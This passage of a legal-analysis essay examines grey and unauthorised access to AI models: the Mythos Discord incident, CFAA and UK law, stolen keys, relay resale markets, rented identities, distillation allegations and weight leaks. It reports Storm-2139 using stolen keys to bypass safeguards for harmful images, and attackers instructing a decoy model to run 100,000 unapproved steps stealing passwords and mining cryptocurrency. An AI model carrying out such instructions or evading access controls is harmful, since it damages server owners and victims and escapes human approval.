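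Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use Mythos. The evidence for what the group did with it is weaker, because it comes from one anonymous person, apparently the contractor, who had an obvious reason to make the group sound harmless. The demonstration could not show what everyone had typed over the previous two weeks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. ProPakistani's *Irony* reports that Anthropic also told The Register, a technology news site, that people outside Glasswing may have used the model, though not through the production API that serves ordinary customers. This comes close to confirming that outsiders got in, but it leaves open who they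 were and what they did.

Accounts of the dates differ. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, says the group gained access in February, but also that it did so on the day of the model's debut, which was 7 April, so February is almost certainly a mistake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports* dates Bloomberg's article to 22 April. Bloomberg published it late on 21 April London time, when it was already 22 April in Singapore.

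Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the government had restricted Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used it. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it had gained access, and nothing in his report connects it to the Discord channel. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the restrictions.

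David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, had told Quiroz-Gutierrez in April that if a Discord group had the model, China must already have it too. He offered no evidence for that. He also said, more plausibly, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made it likely that somebody would eventually let in an outsider.

### The contractor's position

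The contractor had permission to use some Anthropic models for evaluation. If that permission did not include Mythos, the contractor's access was grey. It probably also broke the contract with the evaluation company, though that contract is not public.

Under the CFAA, the contractor has a decent defence to a charge of acting without authorization, at least if the evaluation work permitted them to enter the vendor's system. A prosecutor or Anthropic would do better to argue that the contractor exceeded authorized access by using a model that was off limits. That argument depends on how the vendor had set up the system. If the contractor had to get past a control meant to keep evaluators away from Mythos, the model was closed to them and the case is fairly strong.

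If the evaluation login worked on Mythos as soon as the contractor found it, the case raises the question that *Van Buren* left open. The only barriers would have been the terms of the job and the model's undisclosed location. Anthropic could argue that an undisclosed location is a kind of gate. That argument seems weak to me, since people usually keep an address private in addition to locking the door, but no Supreme Court decision rules it out.

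The contractor's purpose would not matter under the CFAA. If the evaluation company had assigned Mythos to the contractor, building websites with it for fun would have broken the company's rules but not the CFAA. Letting friends in is more serious, because the contractor could be liable as an accomplice to their access even if the contractor's own use was lawful. Nosal was guilty as an accomplice although he never ran a search.

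The answer is clearer under British law, though that law would apply only if the people or the computers had a significant link to the United Kingdom, and none has been reported. The contractor resembles the American Express employee, who could open accounts that nobody had assigned to her. Permission to evaluate some models is not consent to use another, even if the login worked. The prosecution would also have to prove that the contractor knew this, and the group's efforts to avoid detection would help to prove it.

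### The other members' position

The other members were not admitted by anyone who had the power to admit them. They also had no contract with the evaluation company to break. If any of them had an ordinary Claude account, it gave them permission to use Anthropic's public service but not a vendor's test system. They therefore could not have "exceeded" authorized access to that system, so the CFAA question is whether they had any authorization at all.

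The answer depends on how the group got in, and press accounts differ. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says that the group used the contractor's credentials. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that the contractor got in and then opened the model to colleagues. Both were summarising Bloomberg, which says more vaguely that the group used "access the person had" as a contractor. The difference probably comes from paraphrase, so neither version is safe to rely on.

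If the members used the contractor's login, *Nosal II* is the closest precedent. The contractor had no power to share Anthropic's permission, just as Nosal's assistant had no power to share Korn/Ferry's. A defence lawyer would point out that Korn/Ferry had revoked Nosal's access, while Anthropic had never given the members any access to revoke. That difference is real, but it would be odd to treat people who never had permission more leniently than a former employee who lost it.

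The members would have a better defence if they reached the model by finding its address, with no login at all. Andrew Auernheimer and a partner collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T's website with a program that guessed ID numbers in web addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA. In 2014 another federal appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so it never ruled on whether guessing an address can be unauthorised access. It did remark that the evidence didn't show he had broken through a password or similar barrier.

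The route they took makes little difference under section 17, because neither Anthropic nor the vendor consented to their access and the contractor was not entitled to give that consent.

Members who relied on the contractor's login had grey access, and any who got in without it had unauthorised access. A court can still find that someone with grey access acted "without authorization" under the CFAA, as the Ninth Circuit did with Nosal's colleagues.

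### Stolen keys and hijacked servers

A thief who uses a stolen API key has a much weaker case than anyone in the Discord group, because not even the account holder agreed to let the thief in.

People now sell stolen access to AI models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in 2026 that his team had seen a significant rise in "LLM-jacking", the theft of access to AI models or of the computing power to run them. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Google's researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut the price of a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

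Whether a buyer knew that an account was stolen matters in both countries. A buyer who paid slightly below the usual price to a professional-looking reseller, whose relay may mix stolen accounts with paid ones, can believably claim not to have known. The claim is much less believable from someone who paid $6 and received a guarantee against being banned.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia, under the CFAA and several other laws. According to Microsoft, the group collected keys that customers of its Azure OpenAI service had left exposed online, and wrote software that used them to reach the models and bypass their safeguards. Microsoft says the group then sold access, with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025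 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

These are Microsoft's allegations, and an early seizure order is not a final judgment on them. The case illustrates why a provider might sue as well as disable stolen keys. Disabling a key stops one customer's losses, but the group could switch to another stolen key. The lawsuit let Microsoft act against the website and the people behind it.

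Attackers also look for models running on other people's servers. Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. The requests are evidence of widespread scanning, but one decoy cannot show how many real servers attackers have taken over.

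One set of operators sent the decoy their full instructions, apparently believing it was a real model. They wanted it to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, finding new targets, stealing data and passwords, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. If the model had been real, its owner would have paid for the computing, and the attacks would have been harder to trace to the operators.

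Someone can have permission to use a model without having permission to use the computer it runs on. For example, a hospital might run a model with published weights on its own server and forget to set a password. The model's licence may allow anyone to use it, including an attacker, but it gives nobody a right to use the hospital's machine, so the hospital has a complaint even though the model's developer does not. LB.ua also describes criminals and state-linked groups breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own models.

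In the United States, the attacker could argue that using a server with no password is not access "without authorization". In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit said that this phrase probably does not apply to web pages open to the general public. But hiQ had copied public profiles that LinkedIn displayed for people to read, whereas a hospital does not put a server online for strangers to use at its expense. The argument also helps little once the attacker steals passwords or installs mining software, because the CFAA separately prohibits damaging a computer. In Britain, access without the hospital's consent would be an offence if the attacker knew the hospital had not consented.

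### Access opened by mistake

Sometimes a developer opens access by mistake. In November 2024, some ChatGPT users could briefly use the full version of o1, which OpenAI had so far released only in preview. OpenAI told the news site Futurism that it had been preparing limited outside access when it ran into a problem, which it had since fixed.

The users had valid accounts, and OpenAI's service answered them. The gate was therefore up under *Van Buren*'s test, even though OpenAI had not meant to raise it. A user who picks an unfamiliar model from a menu has an even better defence, because the menu offers that model. Someone who alters a web address to reach a hidden model is in a position closer to Auernheimer's or, in Britain, Cuthbert's.

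Under section 17, a developer could argue that a faulty setting is not consent. But the prosecution must also prove that the user knew the access was unauthorised, and most people reasonably assume that a company means to offer whatever appears in its product. A user who posts that she has found a secret model and urges everyone to try it before the company notices would find it hard to claim that she assumed this.

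Once the developer tells users that the model appeared by mistake and asks them to stop using it, they can no longer claim to believe that they have permission. A user who then finds another way to reach the model is in roughly the same position as Power Ventures after Facebook's letter.

A mistake can also expose information about a model without giving anyone access to the model itself. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, a security lapse left details of it in a publicly accessible database, and Fortune used them to report that the model existed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. The details did not give anyone permission to use Mythos or the means to run it.

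## Resale of API access

Many companies resell access to AI models with the developer's approval. Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, and OpenRouter, an American aggregator, gives customers one account and one API for models from many developers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) notes that such aggregators work under enterprise agreements and charge standard rates. Their customers therefore have the developer's permission.

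A relay does much the same technical job without the agreement. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes relays as overseas servers that accept a customer's request, forward it to the model provider as if it were their own, and send back the answer. Customers in China pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and need neither a foreign bank card nor a way around China's internet filters.

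Relays and honest businesses can use the same software. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026), which summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, points out that the main programs Lenhard found relays using are legitimate products. A company could use the same programs to share its own API keys among its staff. Security categories can also cover both kinds of business. MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods includes an entry called *AI Service Proxies* for commercial services that resell access to AI models, a description that would also fit OpenRouter.

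Price is a better indication of whether a reseller is approved. An approved reseller has to pay the developer for what its customers use, so it cannot sell access at a small fraction of the official price for long.

### One request through a relay

Suppose Mei, a programmer in Chengdu, wants Claude to find a fault in a payment system. She buys credit from a shop on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, and connects her coding tool to the address the shop gives her. That address belongs to a relay in Los Angeles, which sells access to the shop wholesale. The relay forwards Mei's request through an account from its pool, which an Indonesian student called Dewi opened for a fee. Anthropic receives the request from Dewi's account through a server in California. The answer goes back through the relay, which can keep a copy of both the request and the answer.

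Anthropic gave Dewi permission to use Claude. She lives in a supported country and accepted the terms herself. She willingly gave her login to the relay, but the terms forbade her to share it, so she could not pass on her permission. The relay then sold access to the shop, which sold it to Mei. Neither seller could give Mei Anthropic's consent, but the sales may still be real contracts, and Mei might be able to demand her money back if the service fails.

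Mei's access is therefore grey. It depends on Dewi's permission, which covers only Dewi. Mei is also in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, but that is a separate problem. If she moved to Berlin and kept using the relay because it was cheap, her location would no longer be a problem, but she would still lack permission.

Anthropic can see very little of the resale of API access to its models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one account that turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Suspending such an account cuts off all its customers but doesn't reveal who they are.

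### Where relays get their accounts

Most people in this trade do only one or two of the jobs involved and never meet the people who do the rest. Qian describes merchants who collect accounts, others who supply foreign phone numbers or payment cards, relay operators who buy from them, and small resellers who buy from the relays. When a provider shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and someone else can reconnect them within hours.

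The accounts come from sources with very different amounts of permission behind them.

| Source of supply | Permission at the start | What it fails to cover | Mei's access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split subscription | A subscriber's own plan | Sharing with other people | Grey |
| Surplus quota | A customer's paid allowance | Resale | Grey |
| Discount arbitrage | A reduced rate for a university or company | People outside it | Grey |
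| Free trial credit | An offer to each new customer | Repeat sign-ups and resale | Usually grey |
| Unprotected support chatbot | A company's right to run the chatbot | General use by strangers | Grey |
| Account opened by a paid stranger | The stranger's own account | Handing it over | Grey |
| Shell company's contract | A business agreement | A hidden owner, or unapproved resale | Grey |
| Account bought with a stolen card | An account obtained by fraud | Depends on whose identity the thief used | Grey or unauthorised |
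| Stolen API key | None that the thief can use | Everything | Unauthorised |

Split subscriptions exploit the gap between a flat monthly fee and the API's charges for each request. Anthropic's largest individual plan costs $200 a month, or $10 per person if a merchant divides it among 20 people. Anthropic presumably sets the flat price expecting most subscribers to leave some of their allowance unused, but a relay uses the full allowance.

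Anthropic sells a business its quota of tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers measure use, only for that business's own staff and products. A business that resells its surplus may still feel that it is only passing on something it owns, because it has paid for every token.

A relay looks most legitimate on paper when it gets its access through a shell company. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that resellers have signed business contracts with Anthropic or AWS through shell companies registered in the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The account is third-hand, as IANS took it from the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, which cited the American news site The Information. If the report is right, Anthropic or AWS did sign these contracts, but a shell company with a hidden Chinese parent may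 break Anthropic's ownership rule, and even one with no Chinese owner has no right to forward strangers' requests.

Some of the supply is criminal. Anthropic says relay operators create accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Lenhard also found people who pay for access, use it and then get their bank to reverse the charge. Qian could not establish how much of the supply is stolen, and nobody else appears to have measured it.

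When someone obtains an account by fraud, it is unclear whether the developer ever gave permission. Two English cases about goods suggest that the answer could depend on whether the fraudster used an invented name or a real person's. In *King's Norton Metal v Edridge* (1897), a fraudster ordered wire in the name of a firm he had invented. The court held that the seller had made a contract with the fraudster, because there was nobody else it could have meant to deal with. In *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003), a fraudster got a car on credit using a real man's stolen driving licence. The House of Lords held by three to two that no contract existed, because the finance company had meant to deal with the real man, who knew nothing about it.

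By that reasoning, an account in an invented name carries real permission until the developer finds out and cancels it, while an account in the name of a real person who never agreed carries none. A court might not extend the two cases to online accounts, because this result is odd and both cases concerned who owned the goods afterwards. This is why the table leaves the stolen-card row open.

Relays rotate among the accounts in their pools. Mei's morning request may run on Dewi's account and her afternoon request on a stolen key, which would change her access from grey to unauthorised without any sign on her screen. She is never authorised, because none of these sources comes with the right to grant her access.

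### Rented identities

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian reported in May that agents were recruiting people in poorer countries to complete such checks in person, but she based this on informal conversations and desk research. In December the newsletter ChinaTalk, which had published Qian's study, ran an investigation by Francis Cheng, a technology journalist in Hong Kong, who had found some of the people completing the checks.

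A 24-year-old Indonesian woman whom Cheng calls Victoria answered an offer on X, opened a Claude account with an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied, and earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1. A university student called Azwa tried the job herself and then became a recruiter. She received 20,000 rupiah for each recruit who finished the job, and the recruit received 30,000. She thought she had invited about 20 people, which would have earned her at most 400,000 rupiah, a little over $20. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

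The brokers had done this before with cryptocurrency exchanges, which also check identities. One broker told Cheng that mostly the same people overseas did the work for both. Another man in the trade wrote on X that his colleagues had been in the same village a year earlier, opening accounts at a crypto exchange.

Some buyers run real businesses. Xiaopai Liu, whose company makes an AI image generator, told Cheng that he needs six or seven of Anthropic's Max subscriptions at a time and has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. He had opened some himself and bought others. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid 1,250 yuan, about $190, for a Max account but could not log in because someone had already changed the password.

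Cheng interviewed people at each end of the trade and matched brokers' photographs to real places in Indonesia, so there is good evidence that the trade exists. But a handful of interviews cannot show how many accounts the trade supplies. Some of the brokers' posts were advertising, and Cheng found no verifiable buyer reviews and no data on how long rented accounts last.

Victoria may have taken on more risk than one would expect for $1. If she accepted the terms in her own name, she is Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic could ban her if a stranger misuses the account. Qian adds that a face recorded for one identity check could later help a criminal open a bank account. Anthropic has a much harder time reaching the brokers and buyers because it has no record of who they are.

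### Prices and the size of the market

Qian found that relays usually charged one yuan for tokens officially priced at one dollar. At the exchange rate in Cheng's article (50,000 yuan to about $7,500), one yuan is worth about 15 cents, so the buyer pays about 15% of the official price. A programmer whose work would cost $300 through Anthropic's API would pay a relay 300 yuan, or about $45.

That fits Qian's range of 70% to 90% below official prices. It is not quite as low as 10% of the official price, a figure that she also mentions and that appears in the headline of *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column on the trade. At 10%, the price would be about 0.67 yuan per dollar.

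Some listings are far cheaper. *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, by skybrian, quotes one from Lenhard's article that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan, or about two US cents, for each dollar of credit, a discount of 98%. The article mistakenly converts this to roughly $0.13 of usage for each $1 spent.

These are advertised prices, and the real discount may be smaller, because a relay can overstate how many tokens a customer has used or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian gathered her figures from public listings, developers' discussions and informal conversations. Her study is a good account of how the trade works, but it has no sample from which to calculate an average price.

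Relays are cheap because strangers share the accounts, so buyers who want an account to themselves lose that saving. One shop that Cheng checked on 30 November was charging $80 a month for Claude Pro, plus $20 for the identity check. The plan cost American subscribers $20 a month in 2025.

The size of the market is harder to establish than its prices. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026, opens in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian District, where six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models, according to one occupant. IANS left out that attribution. According to 안, The Information put the number of resellers in China at somewhere from thousands to tens of thousands. IANS gives only the upper end of that range, "tens of thousands".

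Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reports that Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two related programs that anyone can download. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could shut the trade down.

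A scan of this kind finds software but does not identify its users. One business may run many servers. Some servers may have no customers, since Qian notes that some Chinese developers built their own relays to avoid handing their data to a stranger. The rise from 10,867 to more than 80,000 could reflect longer searching as well as growth. The count of 80,000 servers is compatible with The Information's figure of tens of thousands of resellers, but the two measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

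Team Cymru also found traffic from more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong to a cluster of 304 relays in the United States over eight days in late August. That is about 13 addresses per relay, which suggests that many relays were small, although a whole office can share one address. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 58 times as much data as they downloaded.

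The researchers said that this heavy uploading could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the prompts or confirm distillation. Ordinary programming might produce a similar pattern, because coding tools often send the model long files and the whole conversation so far, and get back a few changed lines.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The company also says the US government bars people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT, but Anthropic describes its own ban as a company decision taken for national security reasons. A buyer who gets round Anthropic's ban breaks the company's rules, but not necessarily US export law.

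### The distillation allegations

A lab that wants to distil Claude needs a very large number of answers, and relays can supply them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

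The same post describes one relay business whose proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and Anthropic did not say how many of the network's accounts were among the 24,000 used in the three labs' campaigns.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said it matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are specific, but outsiders cannot check them because the post includes none of the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused.

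None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Fortune (2026) discussed them alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied. That is a reasonable charge of hypocrisy, but it does not affect whether the labs had permission to use Claude.

Other American companies made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"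 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The memo proposed little action. The government would share information with companies, help them develop good practice and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) mocked the last proposal as a promise to explore measures without taking any.

Anthropic later reported higher figures. Uren reports that in June Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

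On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these firms' model development.

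Anthropic published its own list of seven labs two days later. It shares five names with the agencies' list, leaves out StepFun and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The lists may differ because the agencies were writing about several American developers and Anthropic only about itself.

China's commerce ministry replied to the advisory the next day. According to 안, it said that companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would respond firmly if the United States used it as a pretext to hold back Chinese firms. In its February post, Anthropic likewise describes distillation as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models. The complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms, which the ministry's reply does not address, at least in 안's summary.

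China's internet regulator took more interest. According to 안, again relaying The Information, it questioned all seven companies on Anthropic's list and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. 안 suspects the regulator was worried about Chinese data, including police records, reaching an American company. He discloses that he is a business partner of MiniMax in South Korea.

Qian criticises Anthropic's February post and the White House memo for treating relays as something a few labs designed for distillation. She describes a much larger market of students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers, in which the labs are only some of the customers. Uren agrees and calls distillation an offshoot of that market. Anthropic's evidence largely supports them, since the network with 20,000 accounts also served unrelated customers. But 안 reports Anthropic's later claim that MiniMax secretly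 ran a relay through a separate company, which, if true, means at least one lab was a supplier as well as a buyer.

A relay can save every question and answer, and several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from selling these logs. She could not verify this in May. In September Anthropic said that labs had bought such transcripts from resellers, including relay operators who had saved them without their users' knowledge. 안 reports that the buyer Anthropic named was SenseTime.

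Unlike a lab that opens fake accounts, a lab that buys transcripts has not used Anthropic's computers, and if it never accepted Anthropic's terms, the ban on training competing models does not bind it as a contract. Anthropic would have a much clearer claim against the relay that sold the logs, but would first have to find the operator.

Users can also end up with access they never asked for. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's and kept them as training data. If so, a customer in Paris with every right to use Kimi could have unknowingly used Claude through an account that Moonshot had no right to share. Her access to Claude would be grey, but a prosecutor would have difficulty arguing that she meant to use it.

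### Grey markets in goods

Traders used the term "grey market" long before AI, for genuine goods sold through channels the manufacturer did not approve. In the best-known American case, *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), Supap Kirtsaeng, a Thai student, had relatives buy textbooks in Thailand, where the publisher charged less, and then resold them in the United States. The publisher sued for copyright infringement. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Kirtsaeng, because the owner of a lawfully made copy may resell it even if it was made abroad.

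Like Kirtsaeng, relays profit from price differences and serve customers whom the seller would rather not supply. But John Wiley had already been paid for each book Kirtsaeng resold and had nothing more to do, whereas Anthropic has to run its model again for every request Mei sends. With a split subscription, Anthropic bears the cost of her requests, and with a stolen key, the key's owner may bear it.

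Kirtsaeng won under the first-sale rule, which in American law lets the owner of a lawfully made copy of a work sell it or give it away without the copyright holder's consent. European lawyers call the same idea exhaustion, since the first sale uses up the copyright holder's right to control further sales. Even the disputes over software have concerned copies, so the rule may not help a reseller of Claude access, who has no copy of the model to sell.

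*Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010) concerned used copies of AutoCAD, a design program, that Timothy Vernor was selling on eBay. He had bought them from an architecture firm whose licence did not allow it to transfer them. The Ninth Circuit held that the firm had never owned the copies. Under its test, a customer only licenses a copy, and so cannot resell it, if the agreement calls itself a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. Most AI terms would easily meet that test, even if the customer had received a copy.

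European law is more favourable to resellers. UsedSoft, a German company, sold second-hand licences for programs that customers had downloaded from Oracle's website. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer who pays once for the right to use a copy indefinitely has bought that copy, regardless of the contract's wording. Oracle therefore could not stop the customer from reselling it, provided the customer made its own copy unusable.

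This still gives Mei little help, because Dewi never received a copy of Claude and her subscription lasts only as long as she pays for it. The court also held that a customer with a licence for more users than it needed could not split the licence and sell the surplus, which is close to what a relay does with a subscription. The court treated Oracle's maintenance contracts as services that the resale right did not cover. EU lawmakers had already stated in a recital to the 2001 copyright directive that exhaustion does not arise with services, particularly online services.

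A customer who sells a whole account, instead of sharing it, is trying to transfer their contractual rights to the buyer. Contract law often allows this, but a clause forbidding transfer will usually defeat the buyer's claim against the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell subscribers not to make their accounts available to anyone else. Even a buyer who paid the subscriber in full would have no right to demand service from the provider.

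*UsedSoft* could matter more for a copy of model weights. If Brightwell had sold Castle Freight a copy of its smaller model for a single fee, with no end date, Castle might have been able to resell that copy in Europe, as long as it deleted the original from its own servers. But Castle's licence ended on 30 June, so it had only rented the model, and *UsedSoft* gives renters no right to resell.

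## How weights leaked from people allowed to hold them

Someone who holds a copy of a model's weights can give it to a stranger without accessing the developer's computers, and the developer may not find out until other people start running the model. Meta's LLaMA models leaked this way in 2023, as did a model from the French company Mistral, which users call Miqu, in 2024. In NovelAI's case, an intruder took the image model from the company itself. The release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not have been a leak, although one of the companies behind the model briefly called it one.

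### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights each, on 24 February 2023. The announcement, quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, offered the weights to academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. Approved researchers could lawfully hold the weights under Meta's noncommercial research licence, but they had no right to give them away.

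A week later somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no single server from which a developer could have it deleted. CyberScoop reports that someone asked Meta to add the link to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

The leaker's identity does not appear to be public. Futurism infers that the leaker was most likely someone Meta had given early access. That is plausible, but Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", which could also describe an applicant who lied about being a researcher. If the leaker was an approved researcher, everyone who used the torrent had grey access, because Meta's permission was valid but covered only the researcher. If the leaker applied under a false identity, it is unclear whether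 the original permission was valid at all, as with an account opened by fraud.

People were soon running LLaMA on modest equipment. *Runaway LLaMA* describes the largest version running on a single Nvidia data-centre chip and a 13-billion-weight version on Simon Willison's laptop. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the smaller model into a chatbot on Discord, and users prompted it to write hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, he was allowed to hold the same weights that others took from the torrent, but running a public chatbot probably went beyond the research use that Meta had licensed.

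Meta asked websites to remove the copies. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, shared one of the resulting notices, in which Meta alleged "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". Vice attributes the notice to GitHub, but its wording is almost identical to that of a notice Hugging Face had posted about Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Hugging Face probably wrote it. The legal force of such a request depends partly on whether copyright protects weights. The requests could get web pages removed but could not stop the torrent, and Meta does not appear to have sued anyone for downloading it.

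In a 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the weights so lightly that it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them an API instead of the weights. These are fair criticisms of Meta's security, and carelessness could weaken a trade secret claim, but Meta did not agree to the leak even if it should have expected it.

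VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta was still committed to open science. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. It is hard to know how much the leak influenced that decision. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist already considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

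The new licence covered Llama 2 but not the earlier LLaMA files, so a start-up that had built a product on the leaked weights still had no permission to use them in August 2023. It could get permission to use Llama 2, a better model, so it had little reason to keep the old one.

### Miqu

In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded the language model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the model came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, on one benchmark. Miqu-1-70b used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and users guessed that "Miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means rounding its weights to shorter numbers, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on weaker machines, usually with some loss of quality.

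A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2.

The chain of permission therefore began with Meta, whose public licence let Mistral build on Llama 2. Mistral gave the retrained model to selected customers, and one customer gave an employee access to it. Mistral's contract with that customer is not public, but Mensch's use of the word "leaked" makes clear that the employee had no right to publish the weights. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so quite a few other people may have been able to do the same.

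Meta's Llama 2 licence does not give people who downloaded Miqu permission to use it. The licence let anyone use Llama 2, but as between Meta and a company that modified the model, the company owned its modifications, so Mistral could keep its version private.

Mensch proposed an edit to the Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*, instead of demanding the page's removal. The page was still up when VentureBeat reported his comment. Many users thanked Mensch in the comments, and several asked him to publish the original, unrounded weights. One wrote that the model needed a licence and suggested "apache-2.0-but-leaked". Another called it a stolen model and scolded the rest for demanding more. Mistral does not appear to have issued a licence or published the original weights.

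Other people changed the leaked copy and passed it on. A user called 152334H converted it back to a longer number format, which made it easier to modify but could not restore the lost precision. Someone else built a larger model by stacking three overlapping blocks of 40 layers from that copy. Its page, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, credits Mistral with the "original (unreleased) model", links to the leaked copy and recommends Mistral's official models instead. Anyone who read that page before downloading would struggle to claim they thought Mistral had published the weights.

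### NovelAI

Vice called LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak. A model from NovelAI, a much smaller American company, had already leaked in October 2022. NovelAI sold subscriptions to a story-writing service and had just added an image generator, which ran on a version of Stable Diffusion that the company had trained further on anime-style pictures. An intruder got into the company's private code repositories, and a torrent with the image model's weights appeared on 4chan.

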